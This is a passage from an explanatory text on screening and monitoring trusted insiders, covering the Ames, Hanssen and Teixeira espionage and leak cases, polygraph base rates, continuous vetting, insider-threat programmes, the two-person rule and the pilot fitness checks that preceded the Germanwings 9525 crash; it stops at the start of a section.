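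He had also passed a polygraph when he joined in 1962, and there is no reason to think that result was wrong. By his own account, he first considered espionage in the winter of 1984–85, when a divorce and new debts put him under financial pressure. In April 1985 he offered the Soviet embassy information for $50,000, and in June he handed over documents that identified more than ten important sources. The 1962 test could not have detected an intent that formed 22 years later, but by 1986 he had serious espionage to hide.

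On 2 May 1986 an examiner asked Ames about contacts with foreign intelligence services, leaks of classified information and his finances. His reactions suggested deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said his work against the Soviets made him sensitive to the subject. The examiner accepted this, went through the questions again and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct". When FBI specialists studied the charts in 1993, they concluded that nobody had resolved his reaction to the recruitment question. They also saw significant signs of deception on the questions about leaking secrets.

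By Ames's next polygraph test, the CIA had other grounds to suspect him. A colleague had reported in November 1989 that Ames was living beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000 a year. In December 1990 an investigator wrote a memorandum listing the house, a new Jaguar and several large bank transactions, and requested a background investigation and a polygraph. But the investigators wanted the polygraph to look routine so that Ames wouldn't realise they suspected him.

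Ames took the polygraph on 12 April 1991. The background investigation report, which included a co-worker's remark that he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, reached the security office the same day, too late for the examiner to use. The examiner knew in general terms that Ames's money was in question, but asked only the standard questions about it, including whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames said no and showed no sign of deception. The answer may well have been true by then, because his problem was explaining why he had so much money.

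Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners, and the examiner stopped the test without a result. Four days later, a different examiner repeated the test and passed him. The first examiner noted in the file that Ames was probably not a spy, but that the question of his money left some doubt.

So the charts showed some warning signs both times, and the examiners explained them away. The rarity of offenders helps explain why. An examiner who tests loyal officers every week sees many reactions with innocent causes, and an innocent explanation is almost always right. Other examiners later told the CIA's inspector general that their colleagues had been too friendly, so Ames was not frightened enough to show the expected physical reactions. If they are right, the polygraph depends on fear, so a nervous innocent person may fail and a calm liar may pass.

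Ames's second polygraph pass made the investigators less suspicious of him, and a hasty inquiry in Colombia seemed to confirm his story that his wife's family was rich. In the autumn of 1991 they put their investigation of him on hold. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they took the polygraph and the background report together as "a clean bill of health", although the background report contained several warnings. In September the CIA had let him return to the division that handled Soviet operations, which had forced him out a year earlier.

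Meanwhile, a joint CIA and FBI team had listed 198 employees who had access to the betrayed cases. It planned to polygraph those still on the staff who had not taken a test since 1985. Ames had taken two, so the plan did not cover him. If the list contained one spy, the base rate was about 1 in 200, higher than in ordinary screening but still low. At the strict threshold in the earlier example, about 32 innocent people would have failed if all 198 had been tested.

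Ames's bank records, which the team obtained in 1992, finally exposed him. They showed cash deposits of more than $500,000 and transfers of about $1 million that his salary could not explain. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. His wealth could have come from his wife's family or some other crime, but the matching dates were much harder to explain innocently. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

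### The case for a weak test

A polygraph that rarely catches spies can still be of some use to an agency. Fear of the test may discourage staff from breaking the rules and keep some would-be spies from applying. People may also admit things to an examiner that they would not have written on a form. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph is probably useful in these ways, but added that its usefulness here depends on what people believe about the test and does not show that the test is accurate.

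Ames gave some evidence that polygraphs deter spying. He said after his arrest that he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 had he known he would face a polygraph the following year. A convicted spy's account of what might have stopped him is hardly reliable, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the polygraph's effect. He also said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence and eased his anxiety. So the prospect of a test may deter people from starting to spy, but passing one may encourage people who already have. The National Research Council found strikingly little scientific evidence on what makes a polygraph deter people, so nobody can say how many betrayals it has prevented.

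There is firmer evidence that the polygraph is useful for drawing out admissions. A congressional study in 1983 found that security officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, cared more about what people admitted during the test than about the result. Investigators can check an admission whatever the chart looks like. In 1983 the CIA dismissed a trainee, Edward Lee Howard, after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph examination. The test had correctly identified him as unsuitable, but he had already learned about the CIA's operations in Moscow, and he grew so bitter over his dismissal that he betrayed them to the KGB.

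Defenders also say that an agency can treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The National Research Council recommended this for any agency that kept screening. Doctors use imperfect tests in a similar way, but they usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. There is no such test for spies, so the follow-up is a full investigation, which takes time and may end without an answer. The Webster Commission, which reviewed security at the FBI, reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. Some officers were in effect suspended for years, with a "devastating effect on morale".

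One CIA employee had repeatedly struggled to get through routine polygraphs and seemed to be spending more than they earned. In 1988 the agency's only investigator on the betrayed Soviet cases began a year-long inquiry into the employee's finances. The money turned out to have come from a spouse's inheritance and had nothing to do with the betrayals. The CIA removed the employee from sensitive work anyway. Ames, the real source, had passed his polygraph in 1986.

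Some agencies have rules that protect people who fail a polygraph. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy's policy forbids an adverse decision about access based solely on the test result. The Webster Commission recommended a similar rule for the FBI. These rules make sense when nearly everyone who fails is innocent, but they don't address false negatives, the guilty people who pass. A rule against dropping suspicions solely because someone had passed would have been more useful in the Ames case.

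The National Research Council found that many counterintelligence officials believed passing a polygraph cleared a person. It warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found a similar problem at the CIA, where officers who had come through training, a polygraph and an overseas posting were too often treated as members of a club whose fitness nobody questioned. Such overconfidence is hard to avoid because the polygraph deters people best if they believe it works, and officials who share that belief will put too much trust in a pass.

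### How agencies have used it since

When the National Research Council published its review, 11 federal agencies were using polygraphs to screen employees. Several seemed to prefer a lenient threshold. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 per cent, had reacted significantly or disclosed something substantial in its counterintelligence tests. The FBI tested about 700 staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow, and its director said that fewer than 1 per cent had unresolved results. A lenient threshold spares loyal employees, but it also makes a spy likely to pass. The reviewers thought that Hanssen could have taken three such tests during 15 years of spying and still done considerable damage before being caught.

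The Department of Energy, which had commissioned the review, at first proposed to keep its screening programme. After criticism from senators, in October 2006 it stopped testing people without a specific cause, except for a limited number of random tests. The number of people it expected to test fell from more than 20,000 under the earlier plan to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07. A specific cause could be evidence of secret dealings with a foreign power. The base rate of offenders is higher among people tested for such a cause, so a failed test is more informative.

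Other agencies did not follow. The Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal government was still revising its polygraph rules in 2020.

A commission on security at the nuclear laboratories, led by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, had recommended using the polygraph sparingly for screening. It proposed changes in management and technology to make espionage harder to carry out and easier to notice. The National Research Council favoured this approach because it limits the damage a spy can do after passing every test. Ames carried bags of classified documents out of CIA headquarters, where guards had stopped searching people as they left because the searches were inconvenient.

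## Watching people after access is granted

A check at entry cannot find an intent that has not formed yet, and most known insider threats, including Aldrich Ames, turned against their employers after being cleared. Governments have therefore added checks that continue for as long as a person has access. They search public records for signs of trouble, monitor secure computers and ask colleagues to report concerns.

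### From periodic checks to continuous ones

For decades American agencies repeated the background investigation at fixed intervals, usually every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for a Secret one. Between investigations, they relied largely on staff to report their own debts, arrests and foreign contacts.

In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had received the clearance in 2008, and his next routine review was not due until 2018. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, Shaw and Sellers note that police records documented his psychiatric problems and the risk of violence. Neither his employer nor the clearance authorities had looked at those records.

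In 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces the fixed cycle with continuous vetting. Computers repeatedly search criminal, terrorism, credit and financial databases, foreign travel records and public records such as court filings. A new arrest, a bankruptcy or an undeclared foreign trip can raise an alert. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the service for most agencies. Its staff check whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator decides whether the person may keep the clearance.

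Suppose Nora Feld, the engineer with debts, had listed her foreign friend and received her clearance. Two years later she stops paying her creditors, and one sues. Under the old cycle, the government might not have found out for another three years. Under continuous vetting, an alert could reach a reviewer soon after the lawsuit appears in the records, early enough for her agency to offer help or restrict her access. But if her friend asks her for a document over dinner, no database will record the request. Continuous vetting can detect a new intent only if it, or the trouble behind it, leaves a trace in the records the government searches.

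DCSA withdrew the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Agencies scheduled 7,716 of them in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026. Agencies lose the routine interviews that came with a full reinvestigation, though a reinvestigation in 1991 failed to expose Ana Montes.

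### Coverage, alerts and delays

The government says it has enrolled all its national security staff, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Enrolment has been slower for "public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Officials expected to finish enrolling them by October 2025. But in the second quarter of 2026 the Performance Accountability Council, which leads the reform, put enrolment at 54 per cent of public-trust staff and 78 per cent of the whole workforce. The council plans to enrol everyone by September 2028. It rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor".

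In September 2026 Executive Gov reported that about 948,000 contractor staff were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies nearly 4 million people altogether.

The system produced about 30,000 alerts needing review per quarter in fiscal year 2023 and over 100,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee. Enrolment also grew, so the rise does not show that staff are behaving worse. If each alert concerned a different person, 100,000 a quarter would be about one in 40 of the people now enrolled. Spies are so rare that nearly all of these alerts must concern something else.

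Reviewers may struggle to keep up. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 cases to 27,000 in one quarter. The council says that alerts continue to bring in useful information that nobody had reported. That is better than waiting five or ten years for the next reinvestigation, but it does not show how many betrayals the system prevents.

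The reform also depends on a computer system that the Defense Department began in 2016. The department expected to finish the system in 2019 and now aims to finish development in 2027. It spent $2.4 billion on this system and its predecessors up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz reports that a third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

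Initial clearances are slow as well. In early 2025 agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret cases, against a goal of 114. These figures are uncertain, because GAO found in December 2025 that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80 per cent of the workers going through vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary check, so part of their entry check takes place after they have started work.

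### Insider-threat programmes

Continuous vetting mostly covers a person's life outside work, and insider-threat programmes add monitoring of what the person does at work. The American programmes grew out of a 2010 leak in which Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave a huge number of classified files to the website WikiLeaks. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with access to classified computer networks to set up programmes to deter and detect insider threats. National minimum standards followed in November 2012.

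Under these standards, each agency must appoint a senior official to run the programme and set up a central team, often called a hub, to combine information from its security, personnel, counterintelligence and computer staff. The agency must also monitor what people do on classified networks, tell them they are monitored, and train employees to recognise and report warning signs. The order forbids agencies to use these programmes against disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

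The central team exists because different people tend to notice different warning signs. Suppose a bookkeeper's manager knows that she is furious about a missed promotion, a technician has noticed her copying the customer list, and a colleague has heard her talk about joining a competitor. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, but anyone who knew all three would want to speak to her.

According to a West Point notice (2021), the Army's hub uses artificial intelligence and machine learning to look for patterns in behaviour. Such tools may flag an analyst who suddenly starts reading files unrelated to her work. They will have more trouble detecting one who reads only what her job requires but intends to sell it, because her activity looks normal.

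### The critical-path model

Analysts often organise warning signs with the critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers describe. It has four elements:

- *Personal predispositions* are weaknesses a person brings to the job, such as a serious psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or ties to hostile groups.
- *Stressors* are events that put pressure on those weaknesses, such as a bereavement, a bad performance review or mounting debt.
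- *Concerning behaviours* are signs that others can see, such as security violations, threats or unreported foreign travel.
- *Problematic organisational responses* include ignoring the signs, investigating them badly or dismissing the person in a way that makes matters worse.

On this account, risk grows as the elements accumulate, roughly in that order, though stress and bad handling can come at any stage. Good management or other help can take a person off the path.

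Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Manning. She had suffered bullying and had long been in contact with hackers. Her family life was disrupted, she had lost jobs, and she struggled in the Army. She posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility and reacted violently when a superior criticised her performance. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice against deploying her. It eventually took away her weapon but left her with access to classified files.

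The data behind the model come mostly from studies of people already caught. In a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 78 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent before they handed over protected information. The last two figures come from an unpublished manuscript, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Shaw and Sellers also report that 80 per cent of offenders in a study of attacks on computer systems had already come to their employers' attention, but it is unclear from their notes which study they mean.

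Like Herbig's figures on spies, these figures lack a comparison group, and most people who work anywhere for several years will have a poor review or a quarrel with a colleague. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act on them, but argue that few employees show all four elements. Offenders are so rare, however, that nearly all the employees who do would still be innocent.

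The evidence for the fourth element is also skewed, because if an employer handles a troubled person well and no betrayal follows, the case never enters a database of betrayals. Studies of offenders are therefore bound to find many poor responses, even if similar responses usually do no harm. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* notes that practitioners and researchers have developed and reviewed the model over 20 years. Their experience supports the model as a plausible description of how insiders develop, but does not show how well it predicts who will become one.

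Shaw and Sellers call the science of determining security risks immature. They recommend using the model to assess employees who have already attracted attention and to decide which cases to investigate first. As with the polygraph, this is easier to defend than searching a whole workforce for traitors.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976. In November 1979, eight months after moving to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he offered his services to Soviet military intelligence. He spied in three separate periods, the last of which ended with his arrest in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of sources, and the Soviet Union executed at least three of them.

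Hanssen's entry check had found nothing to suggest espionage. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) concluded that he joined with serious insecurities and a fascination with spying, which did not emerge when he applied. It judged that these flaws probably contributed more to his spying than anything that happened to him in the FBI. He may have been willing to spy from the start and lacked only the opportunity until he was posted to New York. His colleagues saw a devout Catholic with six children and no drink, drug or gambling problem.

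They also saw him mishandle secrets. After 1987 he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. His colleagues informally tried to restrict what he could see, but the supervisor who heard about the breach did not document it. In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors, grew nervous, and reported what he had done as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned him. Later he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer and said he needed it to connect a colour printer. None of his security breaches appeared in his personnel or security file.

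In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck took this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thought Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. The FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass the report on and no central office to receive it.

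Formal checks did no better. Hanssen's only background reinvestigation in 25 years, in 1996, produced several warning signs that nobody resolved. The main investigators had no access to his personnel file or credit reports, did not interview him, and spoke mainly to references he had supplied. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under suspicion. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone alleged wrongdoing. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer instead of Hanssen.

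In the critical-path model, the failure was in the organisation's response. People saw the concerning behaviour, but nobody recorded it in one place or acted on it. The inspector general conceded that Hanssen's breaches did not necessarily show that he was a spy or likely to become one, but said they did show that he was unfit for access to sensitive information. The FBI could therefore have removed his access without determining what he intended.

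Continuous vetting might have revealed Hanssen's debts, which were at their worst in 1999, or the cash he deposited in an account in his own name near FBI headquarters. He told investigators that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. The FBI introduced new checks after his arrest, but the reforms took years. In 2007 the inspector general found that the bureau's computer security had improved but still had gaps, according to the trade publication GCN (2007).

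### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira was an airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with groups on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His colleagues had noticed warning signs, but he kept his access throughout. In September 2022 one of them saw him taking notes on classified material, and his superiors told him to stop. The next month he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and his superiors told him to stop exploring material unrelated to his job. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading such material again.

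The Air Force inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take the action that Teixeira's behaviour required. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost their commands. Some members of the unit had withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general believed that a full report from any one of them could have ended the leak several months earlier.

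So people noticed the behaviour but did not report it. In Hanssen's day the FBI had no proper channel for such reports, whereas Teixeira's superiors had one and did not use it. The Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce in an early version of continuous vetting by October 2021, but this could not easily make up for the missing reports, because police and credit databases do not record what an airman reads at work.

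### Limiting harm without settling intent

American nuclear forces have long had stricter rules because a single betrayal could be catastrophic. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy runs a similar Human Reliability Program. Both combine security checks with medical and psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must report changes in behaviour, and staff must report their own problems. A commander can temporarily take someone off nuclear duties over a new medication, heavy drinking or a family crisis.

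The commander only has to decide whether the person is reliable enough for the work today, so such a suspension does not require proof that anyone means harm. A mistaken suspension is also easier to correct than a mistakenly revoked clearance, because the person can return when the problem has passed. The programme can therefore tolerate more false positives, provided suspension carries little stigma. Staff who think it will ruin their careers have a reason to hide their problems.

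The two-person rule goes further by guarding against the untrustworthy people who pass every check. Whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

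Suppose one officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon if he could. If commanders pair officers at random and their intentions are independent, both members of a pair would be willing only once in a million pairs:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The rule achieves this without identifying any dangerous officer. But the calculation fails if one officer can recruit or intimidate the other, or if the second officer stops paying attention. Partners may also protect each other. In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and not reported it.

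The two-person rule suits actions that are rare, physical and easy to recognise. It is harder to apply to reading, because an analyst can memorise a document while a colleague sits beside her, but it can cover some ways of removing files. After Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, leaked a large number of its documents in 2013, the agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators. Such a rule would also have made it riskier for Teixeira to remove documents, since staff on his unit's night shift sometimes spent hours alone.

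### The costs of watching

Monitoring exposes millions of loyal people to scrutiny in order to find a few offenders. It also requires the government to store a lot of information about their debts, health and families. In 2015, two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. A foreign service could use such files to find the same weaknesses that vetting is supposed to detect.

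False alarms do harm even when nobody loses a clearance. A security director at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, Executive Gov reported. Such an employee may be innocent and not know when the inquiry will end.

Heavy-handed monitoring can also reduce what an organisation learns from its staff. Shaw and Sellers note that some people hesitate to report a colleague because they fear damaging a career or suffering retaliation. Members of Teixeira's unit withheld information because they expected an excessive reaction. An agency that responds severely to every report may receive fewer, and colleagues' reports are often the only evidence of behaviour that computers don't record.

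### Fair treatment as a security measure

Some researchers argue that employers would reduce insider risk more by treating people fairly than by watching them more closely. If resentment leads people to harm their employer, preventing it is better than detecting its results. Fair treatment also doesn't require the employer to work out who is dangerous.

The best evidence concerns ordinary theft. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), the psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied manufacturing plants during a temporary pay cut of 15 per cent. Theft rose where pay fell, but less so where managers explained the cut fully and with evident regret. Unlike most insider research, the study had a comparison group whose pay had not changed. But it covered only a few plants, and factory theft is very different from espionage.

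The evidence on sabotage is weaker. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of attacks in one set of cases involving critical computer systems. They also describe a chief information officer who hacked his former company several years after it dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him, but he had an obvious reason to blame someone else. Dismissed people may also have been more hostile already, so the figure does not show that gentler dismissals would have prevented the attacks.

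Hanssen is a difficult case for this argument. The FBI gave him good evaluations, let him keep his access and hardly supervised him, and he betrayed it anyway. He later said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Montes acted from conviction, which better management would probably not have changed. Fair treatment may be much more effective at preventing theft and sabotage by aggrieved employees than at preventing spying for excitement or a cause.

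Nobody has directly compared fair treatment with surveillance in an intelligence agency, so the claim that fairness works better remains unproven. But monitoring depends partly on fair treatment. Teixeira's colleagues had the information security officials needed, and they might have passed it on if they had expected a measured response.

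## Pilot fitness checks and the crash of Germanwings 9525

Airlines, like intelligence agencies, check people before trusting them and keep checking them afterwards. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, who had passed every check, deliberately flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, spent a year finding out why the system had let him fly. Its *Final Report* (2016) gives the date and result of each check, so we can tell which checks might have revealed his intent and which took place before he had formed it.

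### What each check measures

An airline pilot goes through four kinds of check. The first is *selection*. In 2008 Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, chose 384 trainees from 6,530 applicants, about one in 17. It assessed mental ability, logical reasoning, personality and how well applicants got on with others. Its methods included psychometric tests, simulator exercises, tasks done with a partner, and interviews, some with psychologists.

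A pilot's *licence* and *proficiency checks* both measure competence. The licence shows that the pilot has the necessary knowledge and flying skill. Lufthansa's trainees averaged 750 hours of theory and 240 hours of flying, some of it in simulators, and then qualified on a particular type of airliner. Proficiency checks establish whether working pilots can still fly that type to the required standard.

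The *class 1 medical certificate* is the only one of the later checks that covers mental health. The applicant fills in a form that asks about past and present psychological or psychiatric trouble. A specially trained doctor, the medical examiner, then does a physical examination and judges the applicant's state of mind from conversation, appearance and behaviour. Examiners at Lufthansa's medical centre asked pilots whether they slept well, took any medication or had recently been through something like a divorce or a death in the family. An examiner who has doubts can ask for a psychiatrist's opinion.

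The medical certificate lasts a year for a pilot in his twenties. Between examinations, European rules require pilots to stop flying if they know their health has declined enough to make them unsafe. They must also consult a medical examiner if they start taking any medication regularly. For most of the year, the authorities therefore rely on pilots to report their own illnesses.

### The 1 per cent rule

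The medical examination is mainly meant to estimate the risk that a pilot will become unable to fly. Some European countries accept a risk of up to 1 per cent a year. This limit comes from a calculation in a manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. The calculation starts from a tolerable rate of one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours.

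- Failures of the pilot should cause at most a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacity at most a tenth of those. That leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- A pilot's collapse is most dangerous in the critical phases of a flight, which make up about a tenth of it. Collapses can therefore be ten times as frequent, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- If one pilot collapses, the other will fail to take over at most once in 100 times. This allows collapses to be another 100 times as frequent, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
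- A year has roughly 10,000 hours, and 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 1 per cent.

This is reasonable for heart attacks, because the other pilot can usually land the aircraft. It does not work for a pilot who means to crash, because he can wait until the other pilot leaves the cockpit. Without the hundredfold allowance for a second pilot, the acceptable risk falls to 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, a year. The BEA proposed a target at least this strict for mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash. A pilot acting on purpose can also choose when to act, so the tenfold allowance for critical phases should arguably be dropped too, which would make the limit 1 in 100,000.

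The BEA admitted that even a risk target of 1 in 10,000 might be hard to reach. Doctors have good data on the risk of some heart conditions, but not on how often people with uncommon mental disorders become dangerous. A medical examiner who talks to a pilot once a year cannot tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

### The first illness

Lufthansa selected the co-pilot in early 2008, when he was 20. On 9 April its medical centre gave him his first Class 1 medical certificate, without restrictions. In August he developed severe depression and had suicidal thoughts. He began flight training in September but stopped in November. From January 2009 he had psychotherapy and took antidepressants.

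The medical checks detected this illness. When the co-pilot applied to renew his certificate in April 2009, he stated on the form that he had been in hospital, and the centre withheld the certificate. On 14 July it formally refused him and informed the German aviation authority. But his own psychiatrist had written on 10 July that he was "entirely healthy". A psychiatrist working for the centre read that report, spoke to his psychotherapist by telephone and agreed that the depression was over. On 28 July the centre issued a certificate with a waiver, under which it would become invalid if the depression returned.

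The BEA had some doubts about this decision. The co-pilot had only just stopped taking antidepressants, and his psychotherapy continued until October, so the centre had little time to see whether he was stable without treatment. The centre that had refused him also made the second decision, because German rules at the time did not require it to refer the case to the aviation authority. An independent review might have refused him, though the BEA thought it might equally have approved him. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked at translated reports on his illness and granted him the lower class of certificate that private pilots need.

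Lufthansa's medical examiners renewed his class 1 certificate every year from 2010 to 2014. All of them knew about the waiver and his history, but none saw a reason to send him to a psychiatrist. The last of these examinations took place on 28 July 2014, when he was already flying for Germanwings. He passed a proficiency check on 28 October. His flight instructors and examiners had rated him "above standard", the same rating the captain had received from his.

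### The last four months

In December 2014 the co-pilot began consulting doctors about problems with his eyesight and sleep. Several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. On 17 February 2015 a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and a psychosomatic disorder (physical symptoms caused by mental distress) and referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist. A week later a psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant. On 10 March the doctor who had referred him suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

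Two days later this doctor signed the co-pilot off work for 19 days, which covered the date of the crash. The co-pilot did not send the certificate to Germanwings. He took a shorter sick leave, from 16 to 22 March, and then went back to work.

On 24 March, during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot then set the aircraft to descend and kept the door locked until the crash. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop hijackers, and the captain could not get back in. Flight data suggest that the co-pilot may have rehearsed on the outbound journey that morning. The BEA describes no earlier sign of a plan.

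Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the evidence was consistent with a psychotic depressive episode that began in December. They could not make a firm diagnosis because the co-pilot's relatives and private doctors had exercised their right not to be interviewed. The experts also could not rule out other conditions, including a personality disorder.

### Which checks could have found the intent

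| Check | Date | Result | Co-pilot's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Early 2008 | Passed | No known illness |
| First medical | 9 April 2008 | Fit, no restrictions | No known illness |
| Medical after first illness | 28 July 2009 | Fit, with waiver | Judged to have recovered |
| Last medical | 28 July 2014 | Fit, same waiver | No sign of relapse |
| Last proficiency check | 28 October 2014 | Passed | No sign of relapse |
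| Consultations with private doctors | December 2014 to March 2015 | Anxiety disorder, later possible psychosis | Ill |
| Colleagues' observation on 35 flying days | December 2014 to March 2015 | No reported concern | Ill |
| Duty to report his own illness | December 2014 to March 2015 | He did not report it | Ill |

The co-pilot's formal checks all took place before he became ill again, so probably before he intended to crash the plane. His medical certificate was valid until 14 August 2015. The normal period for extending it began 45 days earlier, on 30 June, more than three months after the crash. He could have gone to a medical examiner sooner, but only the duty to report his own illness required him to.

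More frequent examinations would have improved the chance of detecting the co-pilot's final illness, but not by enough. The illness lasted about 16 weeks, so a yearly examination on a random date would have had a little under a one-in-three chance of falling within it. Only five weeks passed between the first psychiatric referral and the crash, and the chance of an examination falling within that period was about one in ten. An examiner who saw him then would still have had to notice symptoms that his colleagues had missed, or persuade him to admit them.

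After December the airline could have learned of his illness only from him, his doctors, his family or his colleagues. BEA's *Accident Airbus A320 registered D-AIPX operated by Germanwings on 24 March 2015* (2016), a slide presentation of the findings, treats these people as layers of protection, along with the medical examination and the second pilot. Colleagues were a weak layer because pilots at a large airline may fly together only a few times, which gives them little chance to notice a gradual change.

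The co-pilot's intent appears to have formed during an illness that began after he last saw a medical examiner. Nothing in the BEA's findings suggests that he meant to harm anyone at the time of that visit or when Lufthansa selected him. Ana Montes, by contrast, already worked for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. The co-pilot did conceal his condition from the airline, but he also told several doctors about his symptoms and accepted treatment, which a hostile agent would be unlikely to do.

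His earlier depression was a known weakness, and the waiver shows that the medical centre had considered that he might relapse. But a history of depression is very poor evidence that someone will harm others. About one person in ten reports having had a period of depression, and almost none of them ever commit an act like this.

### What the waiver failed to require

The waiver made the certificate invalid if the co-pilot's depression returned, but it included no way to find out whether it had. It did not require him to see a psychiatrist regularly or have medical examinations more often than other pilots his age. After the centre issued the waiver, no psychiatrist or psychologist took part in any of his renewals. Examiners asked him the usual questions and watched how he behaved.

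The co-pilot's waiver was valid only if his depression did not return. It was a mistake to depend on him to report a relapse, because doing so would have ended his career.

The illness weakened this arrangement further. To report a relapse, a pilot has to recognise that he is ill, judge how dangerous it is and decide to act, and psychotic depression can affect all three abilities. The BEA found signs that the co-pilot knew that he was unwell and that his medication could affect flight safety, but it also thought his illness had probably impaired his judgement.

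### What disclosure would have cost

The co-pilot also had strong financial reasons to keep quiet. Training a Lufthansa pilot cost about €150,000, of which the trainee paid €60,000. He had borrowed about €41,000 toward his share. If he had become permanently unfit to fly within his first five years, insurance arranged by Germanwings would have given him a single payment of €58,799. That would have roughly covered his share of the training cost but not replaced his income.

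The company gave better cover only to pilots who were at least 35 and had served for ten years. Most Lufthansa pilots bought extra insurance, but the co-pilot had none. In an email in December 2014, the month his symptoms began, he wrote that the waiver was making it hard for him to get any.

The co-pilot had disclosed his first illness in 2009, when he was still a trainee, and received a waiver that later made it harder to insure himself against another one. When he fell ill again, he had less protection than a colleague with no recorded history, and he stood to lose a career he had worked towards for years. The BEA pointed out that airlines select pilots for their motivation and passion for flying, qualities that make losing a licence harder to bear.

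None of this proves that money or ambition kept him silent, and his illness may have mattered more than either. The BEA called his fear of losing the right to fly "probable" and listed his finances as a possible factor. But if even a healthy pilot in his position would have had reason to hide a relapse, it was unwise to rely on him to report one while he was ill.

### The doctors who knew

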